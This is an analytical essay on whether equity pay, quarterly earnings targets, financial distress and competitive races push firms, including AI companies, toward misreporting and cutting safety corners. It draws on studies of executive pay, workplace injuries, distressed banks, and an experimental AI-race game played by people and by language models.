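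### Which kind of stake do people in AI companies hold?

The evidence suggests that options make chief executives take somewhat more financial risk and may lead them to treat workers slightly worse. The effect is largest for those who are new to the job and hold little else in the company, which does not describe most founders of AI companies well. A founder who has owned shares from the start has a large delta and almost no vega. Both the theory and the recall study suggest that new options should affect such a founder very little.

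Early employees are in a similar position even if they formally hold options. Anthropic's value has grown about 250-fold since 2023, so an option granted that year with an exercise price near the share price now works almost exactly like a share. An employee who joined in late 2026 and received options at the current price would have a much stronger reason to favor a gamble. If the company granted restricted shares instead, the new employee would also gain little from added volatility. A later section covers what the companies actually grant.

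A stake that behaves like a share does not make its holder careful about harm to other people. Suppose the bold project's success would now raise the share price to $240, while failure would wipe out the company and also do $90 of damage per share to people outside it. A shareholder would prefer this project to a certain $110 because it pays $120 on average. If we also count the damage to outsiders, the average falls to $75. Because a share can't fall below zero, it works like an option when a disaster's losses exceed the company's value.

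This matters more for AI than for most of the industries in these studies. The usual remedy for too much vega is to replace options with shares, which restores an executive's interest in avoiding ordinary failures. But it doesn't make executives account for catastrophic damage beyond what the company could pay for, so redesigned pay has to address that damage separately.

The benefits of staff options also apply only partly to AI companies. Options could help an AI company keep experienced safety researchers, who know the weaknesses of earlier models, and could encourage staff to point out one another's mistakes. But the harm from a bad launch may fall on people anywhere, so AI researchers are not exposed to a dangerous model in the way that factory workers are exposed to a dangerous machine. A researcher with several million dollars in options they can't yet use also has a strong reason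 to stay at the company, and perhaps an equally strong reason not to warn outsiders about it.

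## Do high valuations and profit targets lead firms to manipulate results and skimp on safety?

An executive who holds shares or options gains when the share price rises, whether the company has become more valuable or only looks as if it has. Investors judge a listed company partly by comparing its quarterly profit with analysts' forecasts, and even a small shortfall can lower the share price. eBay's share price fell 22 percent when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*. Many managers respond with earnings management, which means using accounting choices or cuts in real spending to bring reported profit to a target.

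### Two ways to reach a target

Accounting choices can change a company's reported profit without changing its business. Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), in *CEO incentives and earnings management*, explain this with a goose that lays golden eggs. Suppose a company pays $10 million for the goose and sells $1.5 million of eggs a year. If it expects the goose to live for ten years, it counts $1 million of the cost each year and reports a profit of $500,000. If it expects 20 years, it counts $500,000 a year and reports a profit of $1 million, even though it has the same eggs and the same cash. An AI company makes a similar judgment when it decides how many years its chips will last.

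A company can also raise this quarter's profit by putting off work that costs money. *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (Jensen, 2005) reports a survey that asked 401 chief financial officers what their companies might do, within the accounting rules, if profit seemed likely to miss a target. About 80 percent said they would reduce or delay spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. More than 55 percent would delay a new project even if this made the company slightly less valuable, and almost 40 percent would book revenue early or encourage customers to buy sooner.

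Safety work is easy to put off in the same way, because it costs money now and its benefits come later and go unnoticed if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company is $2 million short of its forecast and postpones a $2 million inspection until the next quarter. It reaches the target, and its accounts are accurate, so an auditor has no reason to object. The delay does no harm unless the inspection would have found a fault. But unlike accounts that mislead investors, a postponed inspection can by itself make a factory more dangerous.

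A target also makes the reward for extra profit uneven. If a company is one cent below its forecast, the next cent of profit may be worth far more than the one after it. Managers at a company of any size then have a strong reason to find that cent.

### When no honest result can justify the share price

Jensen, an economist, argues that shares overvalued by 100 percent or even 1,000 percent can push a company's managers toward deception. Except by luck, such a company can't produce the profits that its share price implies.

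Managers enjoy having overpriced shares at first, because investors admire them, their options gain value, and they can easily raise money. In time they realize that they can't meet investors' expectations. Once they run out of good investments, they make bad ones to keep up the appearance of growth, such as buying other companies with their overpriced shares. Some then turn to misleading accounts and finally to fraud. Jensen thinks that if a chief executive asked the board to help bring the share price down, the board would probably reply that someone else could do the job.

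Jensen guesses that the American energy company Enron was worth about $30 billion when its market value peaked at $70 billion. Its managers tried to defend the other $40 billion by hiding debts and manipulating accounts, and destroyed the $30 billion as well. Overvaluation can also do damage without fraud. When the online toy shop eToys listed its shares in 1999, the stake of its chief executive, Toby Lenk, was worth $850 million by the end of the first day. Lenk told the finance chief, "We're going to live to regret this." The company still built enough capacity for $500 million of sales, never sold more than $200 million, and filed for bankruptcy 21 months after listing.

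Jensen chose examples that ended badly and left out companies that later justified a very high valuation, so the examples can't show how often a high share price leads to deception. Jensen's test for overvaluation is also hard to use, because it depends on whether managers think they can deliver the results the share price requires, and outsiders usually learn what managers thought only after a scandal.

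Even if Jensen is right, the danger comes from the gap between a company's price and what it can deliver. A company worth $1 trillion and priced at $1 trillion is under no such pressure, while one worth $10 million and priced at $100 million is under a lot.

For the argument to apply to an AI company, its managers would have to doubt that the company could meet investors' expectations, lose a good deal if the share price fell, and be able to hide the problem for a while. A fall in the share price would hurt most AI companies, because they pay their staff partly in shares and need to raise very large sums for computing power. Problems might also be fairly easy to hide, because although auditors can check revenue, investors can't easily check claims about what the next model will do or how safe it will be.

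It is much harder to know whether managers privately doubt their company's market value. Anthropic's fell by roughly two-fifths within weeks of its listing. That shows investors are very unsure what the company is worth, but not whether the earlier or the later value was closer to the truth.

A price that is fair today can also lead to Jensen's problem later. Suppose an AI company has a 10 percent chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 90 percent chance of being worth $50 billion. Its fair price is about $1 trillion, but there is a 90 percent chance that its managers will eventually learn it is worth about a twentieth of that. If they learn this before investors do, they will be running an overvalued company. Companies whose value depends on a small chance of an enormous payoff are therefore more likely than others to become overvalued in this way.

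The deception might still have little to do with safety, since managers could exaggerate next year's revenue while testing their models carefully. Safety would suffer if they launched a model early to show growth, or hid a dangerous flaw because fixing it would cause a delay and disappoint investors.

### Does equity pay encourage misreporting?

Jensen thought paying managers in shares and options makes overvaluation more dangerous, like "throwing gasoline on a fire". Studies conflict on whether executives with more equity misreport more often.

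Bergstresser and Philippon studied American companies in the 1990s. They estimated how much a chief executive would gain from a 1 percent rise in the share price, then divided that gain by the sum of the gain, salary and bonus. For example, a chief executive with $100 million in shares would gain $1 million from a 1 percent rise. If salary and bonus came to $3 million, the ratio would be 25 percent. They compared this ratio with the size of the company's accruals, the gap between its profit and its cash flow. Large accruals, positive or negative, can be a sign that a company has moved profit from one year to another.

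Among companies with assets below $1 billion, accruals were larger by about 2 percent of assets when the chief executive's ratio was at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th, after adjusting for factors such as size, age and growth. That difference is sizable, since accruals averaged about 9 percent of assets. The link was weaker at larger companies. Chief executives also cashed in unusually large numbers of options in years when accruals were high and positive, which is when a manager with inflated profits would want to sell.

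Large accruals are weak evidence of dishonesty, because an honest, fast-growing company can have them too. Burns and Kedia (2006) used a more direct sign, whether a company later had to correct its accounts. They also found a link between these corrections and the chief executive's delta, which is how much the executive's wealth changes with the share price.

Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006) found no link between delta and accounting fraud cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, studied corrected accounts, shareholder lawsuits and SEC cases between 2001 and 2005. They found no evidence that higher delta led to more of any of these, and some evidence that it led to fewer.

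### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose which companies to compare. Two studies, one by Bergstresser and Philippon and the other by Burns and Kedia, used regression, which compares many companies at once and adjusts for their other differences with an equation. If the equation describes those differences poorly, researchers can mistakenly attribute to equity pay the effect of something else, such as fast growth. Erickson and colleagues instead matched each company accused of fraud with others of similar size in the same industry, and checked whether its executives had more equity. The matched companies still differ in other ways, and the samples are small because fraud cases are rare.

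Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker used 19 characteristics, including a company's size, growth and board, to predict each chief executive's delta, which measures how much the value of their stock and options changes with the share price. They then formed 4,559 pairs with similar predicted deltas but different actual ones. Higher delta went with slightly more lawsuits and SEC cases before the pairing but not after it, which suggests that the raw link reflected the kind of company that pays in equity.

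Their negative result is less secure. In one set of pairs, the executives with lower delta had 55 corrections to their accounts and those with higher delta had 31. A fairly modest unmeasured difference between the groups, such as in risk tolerance, could make that gap statistically unconvincing.

Method can't be the whole explanation, however. When Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker applied their pairing method to the older sample from Erickson and colleagues, they found more fraud cases among executives with the very highest delta. The effect of equity may have changed over time. New American rules on accounting and disclosure also came into force around the time the newer sample began.

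*The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) suggested that most researchers had measured the wrong incentive. Misreporting raises the share price for a while, but it is also risky. The paper cites an estimate that companies lose 38 percent of their market value on average after SEC enforcement. Delta measures how much an executive's wealth changes with the share price. High delta increases both the temporary gain from misreporting and the possible loss, so its overall effect could go either way. Vega measures how much an executive gains from a more volatile share price, and high vega makes the executive less worried about the risk.

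The study analyzed 2,446 firms from 1992 to 2009, using both regressions and comparisons of matched firms. Delta predicted misreporting in the regressions but not in the matched comparisons, and this difference reproduced the earlier disagreement. Vega predicted misreporting in both. In a regression that included both measures, the effect of delta mostly disappeared, probably because executives with high delta often have high vega too.

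The effect of vega was large compared with how rare misreporting is. In about 3 percent of the yearly observations, the company later corrected its accounts because of fraud or misrepresentation. Going from the tenth of companies with the lowest vega to the tenth with the highest raised that probability by about 3 percentage points. The result also held in comparisons of the same company across different years, although executives and boards still choose pay for reasons that nobody can fully observe.

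This seems reassuring about AI founders and early employees, who have high delta and very little vega, but low vega isn't enough to rule out misreporting. Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues also found more misreporting where executives had large paper gains on their options, even after allowing for vega. Jensen describes a similar finding from a comparison of 100 companies that corrected their accounts with 100 that did not. The chief executives of the first group had average paper gains of $30.1 million on their options, compared with $2.3 million in the second. People with a fortune on paper, such as early employees at an AI company, may be tempted to protect it until they can sell.

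Outside checks also seem to matter. Jayaraman and Milbourn, in *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting*, found that equity pay was associated with misreporting only when the company's auditor had little expertise in its industry. This may be another reason for the conflicting results, since a study of well-audited companies could find no link even if equity pay does tempt CEOs to misreport. It is also a reason for concern about AI safety claims, because there are few experienced independent auditors to check them.

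### More injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

None of these studies measured safety, but Caskey and Ozel (2017) did in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*. They matched injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration with companies' profits and analysts' forecasts from 2002 to 2011. After leaving out financial firms and regulated industries, they had 35,350 records from 868 companies, each covering one workplace, such as a factory or warehouse, for one year.

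The study compared companies that met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share with companies that beat it comfortably, just missed it, or missed it by a lot. Some companies in the first group would have missed the forecast without a final effort to reach it.

At companies that just met their forecasts, the median workplace had 4.24 injuries or illnesses a year per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found that the rate was 5 to 15 percent higher at the companies that just met their forecasts.

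The comparison with companies on both sides of the target makes other explanations less likely:

| If injuries rise because | They should be most common at companies that |
|---|---|
| Struggling companies can't afford safety | Miss the forecast by a lot |
| Strong demand makes workplaces busier | Beat the forecast comfortably |
| Managers push to reach the target | Just meet the forecast |

Injuries were most common when a small saving would decide whether a company met its forecast, which is when the pressure to cut spending is greatest. A company that expects to miss by a wide margin gains little from postponing a safety course, because the saving won't be enough, and one that expects to beat the forecast easily doesn't need the saving.

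Companies that just missed forecasts may have pushed their workers too. Because they are in the comparison group, the true effect could be larger than the estimate. It could also be smaller, because this isn't a natural experiment. Managers who like to run a company with little slack may tend both to land close to forecasts and to tolerate more injuries, even in quarters when they are under no pressure to meet a forecast.

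Caskey and Ozel found signs of two ways in which the pressure could cause injuries. One is a heavier workload. Employees produced more at companies that just met their forecasts, which suggests that they worked faster or longer. A 10 percent rise in output per employee went with about 1 percent more injuries at these companies, compared with the others. Output per employee would have to rise by 50 percent to account for a 5 percent increase in injuries, so workload as they measured it explains only a small part of the effect.

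Spending cuts may explain more. Companies that just met their forecasts had higher injury rates when they spent unusually little on overheads. But overheads are only a rough proxy for safety spending, as they were in Chircop and colleagues' study of workplace violations.

The link between narrowly meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and where companies depended on government contracts, which unsafe firms can lose. For example, among companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injury rates were 4.8 percent lower in states with high insurance premiums for workplace injuries. Even so, Caskey and Ozel think managers may not be weighing the savings against the injuries, and may instead pay less attention to a remote danger when a deadline is close.

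Later researchers found similar patterns in other kinds of harm. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which American companies released 15 percent more toxic pollution when they were close to their forecasts than when they were well above or below them. In a 2021 study, companies that just met or beat forecasts were nearly 14 percent more likely to underpay workers illegally. Injuries, pollution and unpaid wages probably don't all peak near forecasts for unrelated reasons, so the case that profit targets cause corner-cutting is fairly good.

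Such targets could matter even at companies that don't pay executives in equity. *Executive equity incentives and opportunistic manager behavior* cites evidence that people try to beat a target even when no money depends on it.

### Being watched and being under pressure

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, even though analysts publish the forecasts that serve as profit targets. Analysts based near a workplace made more difference than distant ones. The link was stronger where a company's governance was weak and where few workers belonged to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety in calls with investors when more analysts followed the company.

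The analyst study is consistent with Caskey and Ozel's result because the two measured different things. Caskey and Ozel looked at how close a company's profit was to its forecast, while the analyst study looked at how many analysts followed the company. A company with 20 analysts could have fewer injuries than one with two analysts in an ordinary year, and still have more than it usually does when its profit is close to the forecast. The finding about local analysts suggests that scrutiny works better when analysts can learn what happens in the workplace. However, analysts may prefer to follow well-run companies, which could explain some of the link between analyst coverage and fewer injuries.

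Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, can both scrutinize a company and put pressure on it. They have good reason to look for hidden problems, and Jensen thought boards should listen to them. Yet UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study in which injury rates were 10 percent higher at companies that short sellers had targeted. The threat to the share price may have led those companies to cut costs before anyone noticed the effect on safety.

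In a 2020 study that the Review describes, workplaces that were easy to reach from headquarters usually had fewer violations than those that were harder to reach. When managers were under pressure to meet a forecast, the easy-to-reach workplaces had more. Managers who can easily visit a factory can enforce its safety rules, but they can also demand more output.

### What should a stock-market listing do?

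Listing an AI company's shares should increase both scrutiny and pressure. The company has to publish audited accounts every year and report results every quarter, and analysts and short sellers start to study it. It also has forecasts to meet and a share price that changes every day. A private company can also have demanding investors and revenue targets, but fewer people find out when it misses a target.

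The best evidence on the combined effect comes from listed companies that went private. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a 2020 study found that worker safety improved over the two years after private-equity firms bought such companies. One possible explanation is that the companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts. The new owners may also have wanted a clean safety record for when they sold the company or listed it again. If the second explanation is right, an AI company should be especially careful in the year or two before its listing, and pressure should harm safety more afterward.

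For an AI company, launching a model earlier might be the equivalent of speeding up a production line. Suppose a new model would bring in $20 million a day, and the company is $200 million short of its quarterly revenue forecast. Launching ten days sooner would close the gap. Managers could also raise profit by postponing expensive safety tests, or by moving the computing power for those tests to paying customers. These shortcuts should be most common near the end of a quarter and at companies close to their forecasts, which outsiders could check. Anthropic went public too recently for its results to provide such a test.

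Scrutiny should help most with faults that customers, journalists or investors can see. But outsiders may not know that an AI company canceled a safety test, and the company won't know what the test would have found. Going public could therefore make an AI company more careful about embarrassing failures and less careful about rare, severe ones. Quarterly accounts wouldn't show this shift unless the company also had to report which safety tests it had planned, completed and postponed.

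## Do firms that are failing or behind take bigger gambles?

A company that can't pay its debts may lose all of its market value, not just the part it would lose by missing a profit forecast. Its owners can then gain from a bet that is bad for everyone else.

Suppose a firm has assets worth $90 million and owes its lenders $100 million. If it plays safe, the lenders take everything. It could instead stake all its assets on a project with an even chance of leaving it with $130 million or $20 million.

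| | Play safe | Bet succeeds | Bet fails | Average result of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | $90 million | $130 million | $20 million | $75 million |
| Lenders | $90 million | $100 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Owners | $0 | $30 million | $0 | $15 million |

The bet loses $15 million on average, but the owners prefer it because under limited liability the lenders bear the losses. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

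Owners are tempted to gamble well before their firm is insolvent. With the same assets and the same bet, owners who care only about their average return prefer to gamble whenever the firm's debts exceed $50 million. If the firm owes $60 million, for example, they keep $30 million by playing safe and an average of $35 million by taking the bet.

### What a firm has left to lose

Charter value, the future profits that a firm would lose if it failed or were shut down, usually discourages such gambles. For example, a bank with assets of $110 million and debts of $100 million might either play safe or make a bet that is equally likely to leave it with assets of $150 million or $40 million. If only today's assets count, its owners get $10 million by playing safe and $25 million on average from the bet. If the bank also expects future profits worth $50 million, playing safe is worth $60 million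 to them and the bet only $50 million. Playing safe is the better choice for the owners whenever the charter value is above $30 million.

Charter value has the opposite effect on a firm that will fail if it plays safe, like the one with $90 million in assets. If that firm also had $50 million of future profits to protect, the bet would be worth $40 million to it instead of $15 million. Future profits give a firm a reason to prefer whichever choice makes survival more likely. But if investors believe in those profits, they should be willing to put in the missing $10 million, which would be better for the firm than betting.

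The US government insured bank deposits for a fixed fee, however risky the bank, which gave banks a reason to take too much risk. Yet the system worked well for most of its first 50 years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition had reduced banks' charter value, meaning the value of their future profits, so they had less to lose. In an earlier version with the same title (1988), Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986 and found that banks became riskier as their charter values fell.

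### Lenders that gambled

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, mostly finance homes. Many were in serious trouble in the 1980s. Some had shareholders, while others were mutuals, which have no shareholders to profit at the depositors' expense.

In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, Esty (1997) found that between 1982 and 1988 profits varied more at thrifts with shareholders than at mutuals, which have none. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership also moved into riskier assets. A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), followed two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One converted, and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it eventually failed.

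Mutuals again failed much less often than thrifts with shareholders in the housing bust of 2007 to 2013, according to *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, even after adjusting for local economic conditions and other differences. These comparisons fit the theory, but thrifts chose whether to convert, and an owner who already wanted to gamble had a good reason to convert. The comparisons are also between types of owner rather than between healthy and failing firms.

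*Going for Broke* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2011) studies New Century, a large American subprime lender, which lent mainly to home buyers with weak credit. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2004, New Century's existing loans lost value. The company then issued far more loans on which borrowers at first paid only the interest. These loans were riskier and depended more on rising house prices, so New Century was increasing its bet on the housing market. It went bankrupt in 2007. The timing suggests that New Century took more risk because its position had worsened, although many lenders that were not in trouble also loosened their standards during the boom.

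Outside finance, Eisdorfer (2008) studied how American firms invest under uncertainty. Healthy firms tend to wait, because they will know more later. Distressed firms invested more as volatility rose, and their investments in uncertain times created less value. Owners would behave this way if they kept the gains when risky investments succeeded and left the losses to lenders when they failed.

### Most distressed banks cut their risk

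*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) tested the theory where it should be strongest, using quarterly reports from 15,915 American banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014. Both periods included a banking crisis.

A bank counted as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on both equity as a share of assets and the Z-score, which measures how large a loss would wipe out the bank's equity, relative to the usual variation in its profits. About 4 percent of the quarterly observations met both tests in the first period and 3 percent in the second. Distressed banks were more than 20 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than otherwise similar banks. Only about 2 percent of all banks failed that quickly.

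Over the following year, distressed banks typically raised their equity by about 0.8 percentage points of assets compared with other banks. This was a large increase, given that they started with equity of only 4.3 percent of assets in the first period and 5.7 percent in the second, and were losing about 7 percent of that equity each quarter. In the first period they also shrank their assets by 8.3 percent and their staff by 7.1 percent relative to other banks. They cut dividends by 25.5 percent in the first period and 30.5 percent in the second, whereas gamblers would want to take money out before a collapse. They also paid depositors slightly lower interest rates, though a bank that wanted money for risky loans would have offered more. Their Z-scores improved and their profits became steadier.

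These results could be misleading if the banks that gambled had failed and dropped out of the data, leaving only the careful ones. Ben-David and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They measured changes over one quarter instead of four, which gives banks less time to disappear, and found a similar pace of improvement. They also found that the banks that later failed had been cutting assets, deposits and staff too. The one hint of gambling was that, in the first period, the banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than other distressed banks.

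The study can't rule out a temptation to gamble. Distressed banks might have cut risk even more without it, and an average can hide a few reckless banks. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a study of listed American banks that tended to take more risk after their share prices slumped. Close supervision by regulators may partly explain why distressed banks cut risk. But the results held when Ben-David and colleagues excluded banks whose low capital had triggered legal restrictions, so direct orders from regulators are probably not the whole explanation.

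### Oil companies, pension funds and the role of lenders

An oil company in trouble can gamble by drilling for a new field. Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, collected data on 184 American oil and gas companies from 1997 to 2010. About 26 percent of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4 percent of wells in proven fields. But in 13 percent of the yearly observations, a company found reserves worth at least ten times what it had spent on exploration. A well takes a few months at most, so a large find could come soon enough to save a failing company.

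The companies took less risk when they were heavily in debt or close to bankruptcy. On average, they put 32 percent of their investment into exploration and other high-risk projects. That share was about a fifth lower when they were among the 25 percent of companies with the most debt, and nearly a quarter lower in the year before bankruptcy, although only 16 companies in the sample went bankrupt.

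Companies that plan to be cautious might feel able to borrow more. To rule out this explanation, Gilje used the unexpected falls in oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008, which hurt some companies more than others with similar debts because their mixes of oil and gas differed. The estimated probability of default rose from 3 to 44 percent in the harder-hit group and from 4 to 18 percent in the other. The harder-hit companies then cut the high-risk share of their investment by about 24 percentage points relative to the others.

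The cuts were concentrated among companies that had borrowed from banks, had to repay soon or had strict covenants, which are loan terms that let a lender step in if the borrower's finances get too weak. None of the banks had forbidden exploration, but they seem to have had enough influence without such a rule. Gilje reached the same conclusion in the 2016 published version.

Rauh (2009) found similar caution in company pension funds. Companies moved their funds into safer investments as their finances weakened, even though a failing company could gamble on shares and leave a government insurer to cover much of any shortfall.

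*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. It found that after hurricanes struck American industrial firms, the moderately distressed ones invested in riskier, less valuable lines of business. Highly distressed firms didn't, because they had broken their loan covenants and their creditors had taken more control. This fits the opening example, in which gambling becomes worthwhile when debts pass $50 million, long before the firm runs out of assets. Firms may be most dangerous when they are weak enough to want a gamble but still healthy enough that nobody stops them.

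### Caution with money can mean less safety

Lenders mainly want their money back, so the restraint they impose needn't protect anyone else. Dismissing 7 percent of its staff makes a distressed bank a safer borrower. An airline may also become a safer borrower by dismissing 7 percent of its mechanics, but this doesn't make its flights safer.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially the smaller ones. This suggests that even the threat of a public and potentially ruinous crash doesn't fully protect safety when money is short.

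*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) gives stronger evidence that a shortage of money causes workplace injuries. Injury rates rose when companies had more debt or lost cash, and fell when they received extra cash. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so cutting safety spending probably hurt the owners too. These companies weren't necessarily gambling, since safety spending may have been one of the easier things to cut.

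The market does not reliably weed out companies that neglect safety. Pagell and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, studied more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years. In general, those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive and did not last as long. The organizations that already had the best chances of survival benefited most from neglecting safety. So strong companies may choose to cut safety, not just weak ones that have to.

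Financial strain therefore seems to predict neglected safety better than it predicts reckless investment. An AI company short of cash might keep the same plans but give its testers less computing power and leave vacancies on the safety team unfilled.

### Playing an AI race for money

A company can also be behind its rivals without being short of money. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in that position. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Each participant played one of two companies developing a technology.

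In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2, or tied players shared the prize.

Choosing Unsafe was risky only for winners, including those who tied. They could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. The table shows each player's expected earnings in a nine-round game and how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

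| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | How often people chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent didn't change how often people chose Unsafe, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that it would. They later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and people chose Unsafe somewhat more often in it. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

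The players may still have taken the danger into account. Even in the riskiest version, a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Both players could see this, so both had a reason to choose Unsafe.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the other player's previous choice. In a simple statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the other player chose it. The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed model, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and the result was barely statistically significant. In the simpler model, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos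 and Han looked for this effect only after their planned tests had failed.

The weak result is surprising because the rules gave trailing players a strong incentive to gamble. A player with no hope of winning earned 1.4 extra points a round by choosing Unsafe and faced no risk, since only winners could suffer a setback. This is close to a pure case of gambling for resurrection. However, the sums were small, a setback hurt nobody else, and the races were short.

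Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models in August 2026 (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini models.

The effect of falling behind also depended on the model. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, a similar model, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. The company executive's described willingness to take risks had a far larger effect. Moving it from the lowest to the highest setting raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

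The models may not always have identified their position in the race correctly. Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. The results are therefore better evidence about these models and their instructions than about how a company would behave.

### Leaders, laggards and debt

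An AI company in trouble may have little ordinary debt but large spending commitments. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments for computing power at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and expected annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of that year. Those figures are a year old, and a company can sometimes postpone or renegotiate such commitments. But like debts, these commitments mean that a company needs fast growth, or investors who still expect it, to keep going.

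Investors' confidence can reduce the temptation to gamble, because an AI company with a promising future can sell shares when it runs short of money, as many distressed banks did. The danger grows if investors lose confidence while the managers still believe in an enormous payoff, because the managers then have a great deal to save and no safe way to do it. The fall in Anthropic's market value after its listing shows how fast investors can change their minds, though the company is still far from distress.

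Lenders might restrain an AI company's finances without making its models safer. Suppose a company must repay $2 billion in June. It can launch a model in May and earn the money in time, or finish testing in September and default. Its lenders would probably prefer the May launch unless they thought an accident was likely to cost them their money.

A bigger prize can give the leader of a race a stronger reason to be careful and a distant rival a stronger reason to gamble. In a hypothetical race, cutting corners lowers the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 55 percent, because the risk of a ruinous accident outweighs the time saved, but raises the rival's chance from 5 to 10 percent. If the prize is $1 trillion, cutting corners costs the leader $50 billion on average and gains the rival $50 billion. If the prize is $10 trillion, both figures rise to $500 billion.

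A laggard with a profitable business elsewhere has more to lose. Meta, for example, arranged about $27 billion of financing in October 2025 for a data center in Louisiana, but it can draw on large profits from advertising. If cutting corners added a 10 percent chance of an accident that destroyed $1 trillion of a laggard's existing business, the expected loss of $100 billion would outweigh the gain from a $1 trillion prize, but not the gain from a prize above $2 trillion. A rich parent company therefore makes a laggard more careful only while the prize is small compared with the parent's existing business.

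So in theory, laggards are more likely than leaders to gamble, especially if they still have a realistic chance of catching up. In Stafford and colleagues' model of races between states, the capable laggard is also the dangerous one. A leader with a rival close behind has the same incentive to gamble, and its shortcuts may do more damage because it usually has the most powerful system.

The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Most failing firms in these studies didn't gamble, and trailing players in the experiment gambled only slightly more often, if at all. But one reckless company that is behind could be enough to change a race. If companies respond to each other as the players did, a rival's shortcut is a stronger reason to cut corners than being behind, and a leader may copy a gamble it would never have taken first.

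## Does believing in a vast payoff change how people judge danger?

The models of races take each company's estimate of the danger as given, but the prospect of an enormous gain could change that estimate. A company's leaders might see the danger clearly and accept it for the sake of the gain, or their hopes might lead them to underestimate it. An outsider could ask to see an honest estimate only in the first case, because in the second the company doesn't have one.

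### How much risk would extra wealth justify?

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

```
v(c) = g/δ
```

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, so v is about 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so the risk is worth taking until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so society should never take the risk.

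The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from extra consumption. If every doubling adds the same amount to their welfare, consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. Society then stops after four and a half years, with a 4 percent total risk of extinction.

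If each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the last, welfare has a ceiling. If the average American's welfare is 6 units today, no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Risking all 6 units to gain one more makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven, or about 14 percent. Jones's limit is half that, because people would get richer without AI too.

The table shows the largest one-time risk worth taking in a fuller version of the model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average.

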